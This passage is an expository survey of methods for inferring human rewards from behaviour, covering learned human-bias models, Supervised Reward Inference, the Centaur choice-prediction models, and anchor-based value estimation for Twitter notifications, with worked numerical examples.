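Designers could also let a program learn how people turn wants into behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network as the human model. The network predicts what the person will do from a map and a reward function. To infer an unknown reward function, the program searches for the one that makes the network predict the observed behaviour.

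Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan, so the researchers had to add assumptions. In every version, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. One version also used 7,000 examples with known rewards. In another, they had no known rewards but assumed that people plan fairly well, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person.

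Two ways of learning the human model were tested on 12 kinds of simulated people in small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. On average, an agent that followed the inferred reward function earned 89.5% of the maximum reward when the program had learned from known rewards, and 86.4% when it had started from a perfect planner. Similar networks trained to assume Boltzmann choice or perfect choice reached 79.7% and 67.0% respectively.

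The networks were imprecise planners, however. The table gives results for simulated people who planned perfectly. The first column of figures is the share of their actions that each program predicted in new grids with the same rewards but different walls:

| Human model | Actions predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of good plans | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
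| Network that started as a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network with neither | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The last network predicted behaviour on new grids best, but its reward function was the worst in the table and captured almost nothing about what people wanted. The exact calculation inferred rewards well but predicted behaviour poorly, partly because several actions were often equally good and it couldn't determine which one the person would take. Accurate cross-prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the inferred values are right.

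Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss of exact planning holds for demonstrators who plan well. But averaged over all 12 kinds of demonstrator, exact planning earned only 71.9%, less than either learned version, because it did badly with those who made random errors.

Schwarzer and colleagues later dropped the human model altogether. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the grids Shah and colleagues had used, it came close to the maximum for all 12 kinds of simulated people.

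The method also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks. In one, the arm has to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the program received only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. An agent trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the behaviour made no progress.

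Even badly wrong behaviour can be informative if its errors are predictable. When the arm always reached for the mirror image of the goal, the program learned to undo the reversal, but random movements destroyed information that no amount of training could recover. Known rewards can therefore reveal a complete reversal, which no comparison between feedback types can do.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, no method can do better on average. Their main condition is that the program is later used on behaviour from the same distribution as its training examples. Suppose 60% of the diners in a dataset really want toast, though all of them always eat cake. The program will assign a 60% probability to Alice wanting toast, which is right for people like those diners but wrong if her café makes cake harder to resist.

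Researchers also have to find out what the diners in the dataset really want. If they ask the diners, and the diners answer to impress, the network will learn to reproduce that error. In the robot-arm tasks, the simulator provided the true rewards. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the agent closed only 2% of the distance in the pick-and-place task.

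### How learned models of choice do on unfamiliar tasks

Alice's lunches will never exactly match the training data, so it matters how well learned models predict choices in new situations. The largest attempts at such prediction use data from psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment, and they reported that it also generalised to experiments outside its training data.

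Later tests were less favourable. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task it had not trained on, and a model built for that task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. They also let Centaur make its own choices in familiar tasks. In one, the first of two options pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then only 20% of the time. People switch after a few disappointing rounds, but in some runs Centaur never switched.

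Centaur could still predict well on this task because people mostly repeat their last choice. Namazova and colleagues point out that a model which always predicts repetition will be right on most rounds but wrong at the switch, the only moment that shows what the person has learned.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finds that such models have little room to improve on the kinds of experiment they trained on but much more on others. It suggests that adding new kinds of experiment would help more than adding participants. It also notes that these datasets never follow one person from one experiment to another, which a program would have to do to learn about Alice in particular.

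In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data from 601 people, each of whom did six of 12 tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. In tasks about risk and delay, the model's average loss was 0.79 with the person's own record and 0.86 with a stranger's, which means it typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 45% and 42%, respectively. In tasks about sorting and estimating things, the loss was almost the same with either record (0.780 and 0.786).

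The researchers then left each task out of the training data in turn. The new model beat a version without the cross-task training on nine of the 12 tasks, mostly by small margins, and did worse on three. So a person's behaviour in one setting carries some information about their choices in another, but current models extract little of it when they haven't been trained on the second setting.

Reward inference also needs more than prediction. Orr and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A model that predicts future choices directly from past ones doesn't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. But many of these experiments give people points, so the reward is at least partly known, and a designer could use them to calibrate a human model for many biases at once. Biases that people actually show would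 then replace the designer's guesses, assuming that Alice chooses lunch the way people choose in paid laboratory games. The results on unfamiliar tasks give that assumption only weak support.

### Trusting one signal

When nobody knows the true reward in any situation, a designer can pick one signal to trust and use it to interpret the rest. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) did this for Twitter notifications. It treated whether a person values a post as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and every behaviour, such as clicking, replying or sharing, as imperfect evidence about it. The evidence is imperfect because people may reply out of anger or keep watching because they can't stop.

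The trusted signal, called an anchor, was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a post they value.

A simple version with invented numbers shows how an anchor gives meaning to the other behaviours. Suppose people value half of all posts and press the button on 2% of them. If they never press it on a post they value, they must press it on 4% of the posts they don't. Now suppose they press it on only 0.4% of the posts they reply to:

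P(not valued | reply) = 0.4% / 4% = 10%

A reply is therefore 90% likely to mean that the person values the post, and nobody had to decide in advance how much a reply should count.

This calculation assumes that replying affects the button only through how much the person values the post. That assumption is false for some behaviours. People often open a post to find out whether they like it, and press the button afterwards. If they press it on 5% of opened posts, the formula gives a probability of 5 / 4 = 125% that they don't value the post, and so −25% that they do. When Milli and colleagues assumed that all behaviours were independent given value, they got negative probabilities for most behaviours, including −1.19 for clicking.

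They fixed this by modelling which behaviours lead to which. In the toy example, if people press the button on 12% of the posts that they open and don't value, the calculation becomes 5 / 12 = 42%, and an opened post has a 58% chance of being valued. These are some of their estimates from three days of real notifications, before and after they allowed for people opening a post before pressing the button:

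| Behaviour | Chance that the person values the post, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Sharing (retweeting) | 0.72 | 0.96 |

To make this correction, they needed to know how often people open posts they value and posts they don't. They estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call the estimate rough, and warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks can get more of them without choosing anything more valuable.

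An anchor can remove an error that all the other behaviours share. People may click on an addictive post, watch it and linger over it, so those signals will all agree even if people regret watching. The anchor button can reveal the error, provided that people who regret watching press it.

The method now depends on that one signal. Suppose that 30% of button presses are on posts people value, perhaps because they want a break from upsetting news. If this happens equally often whatever else people do with the posts, the estimates all move towards 50%, but the ranking of behaviours stays the same. A behaviour that indicates a 90% chance that someone values the post is estimated at 66%, and one that indicates a 10% chance is estimated at 34%.

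A bias that affects only some posts is more dangerous. Suppose people regret half the videos of a certain kind but are so absorbed that they press the button on only 1% of the ones they regret, instead of the 4% the program assumes. They then press it on 0.5% of these videos, and the program's estimate is that they value 87.5% of them. The temptation that keeps people watching also keeps them from pressing the button, so the anchor contains the same error it was meant to remove.

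The orders Alice places privately a week ahead could be the anchor. Temptation at the counter should not affect these orders, but a wish to look healthy would still affect them if she feels it even when she is alone.

A designer has to know why people use an anchor before choosing it. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "Favorite" button because people also use it to bookmark posts or end a conversation, which researchers can learn only by studying users. They recommend comparing the estimates with surveys about what people value, and checking whether more users complain or leave once the system relies on the estimates. Their own test was whether the estimates ranked behaviours in a sensible order, with sharing above clicking, but the anchor in which 30% of presses were on valued posts would have passed it.
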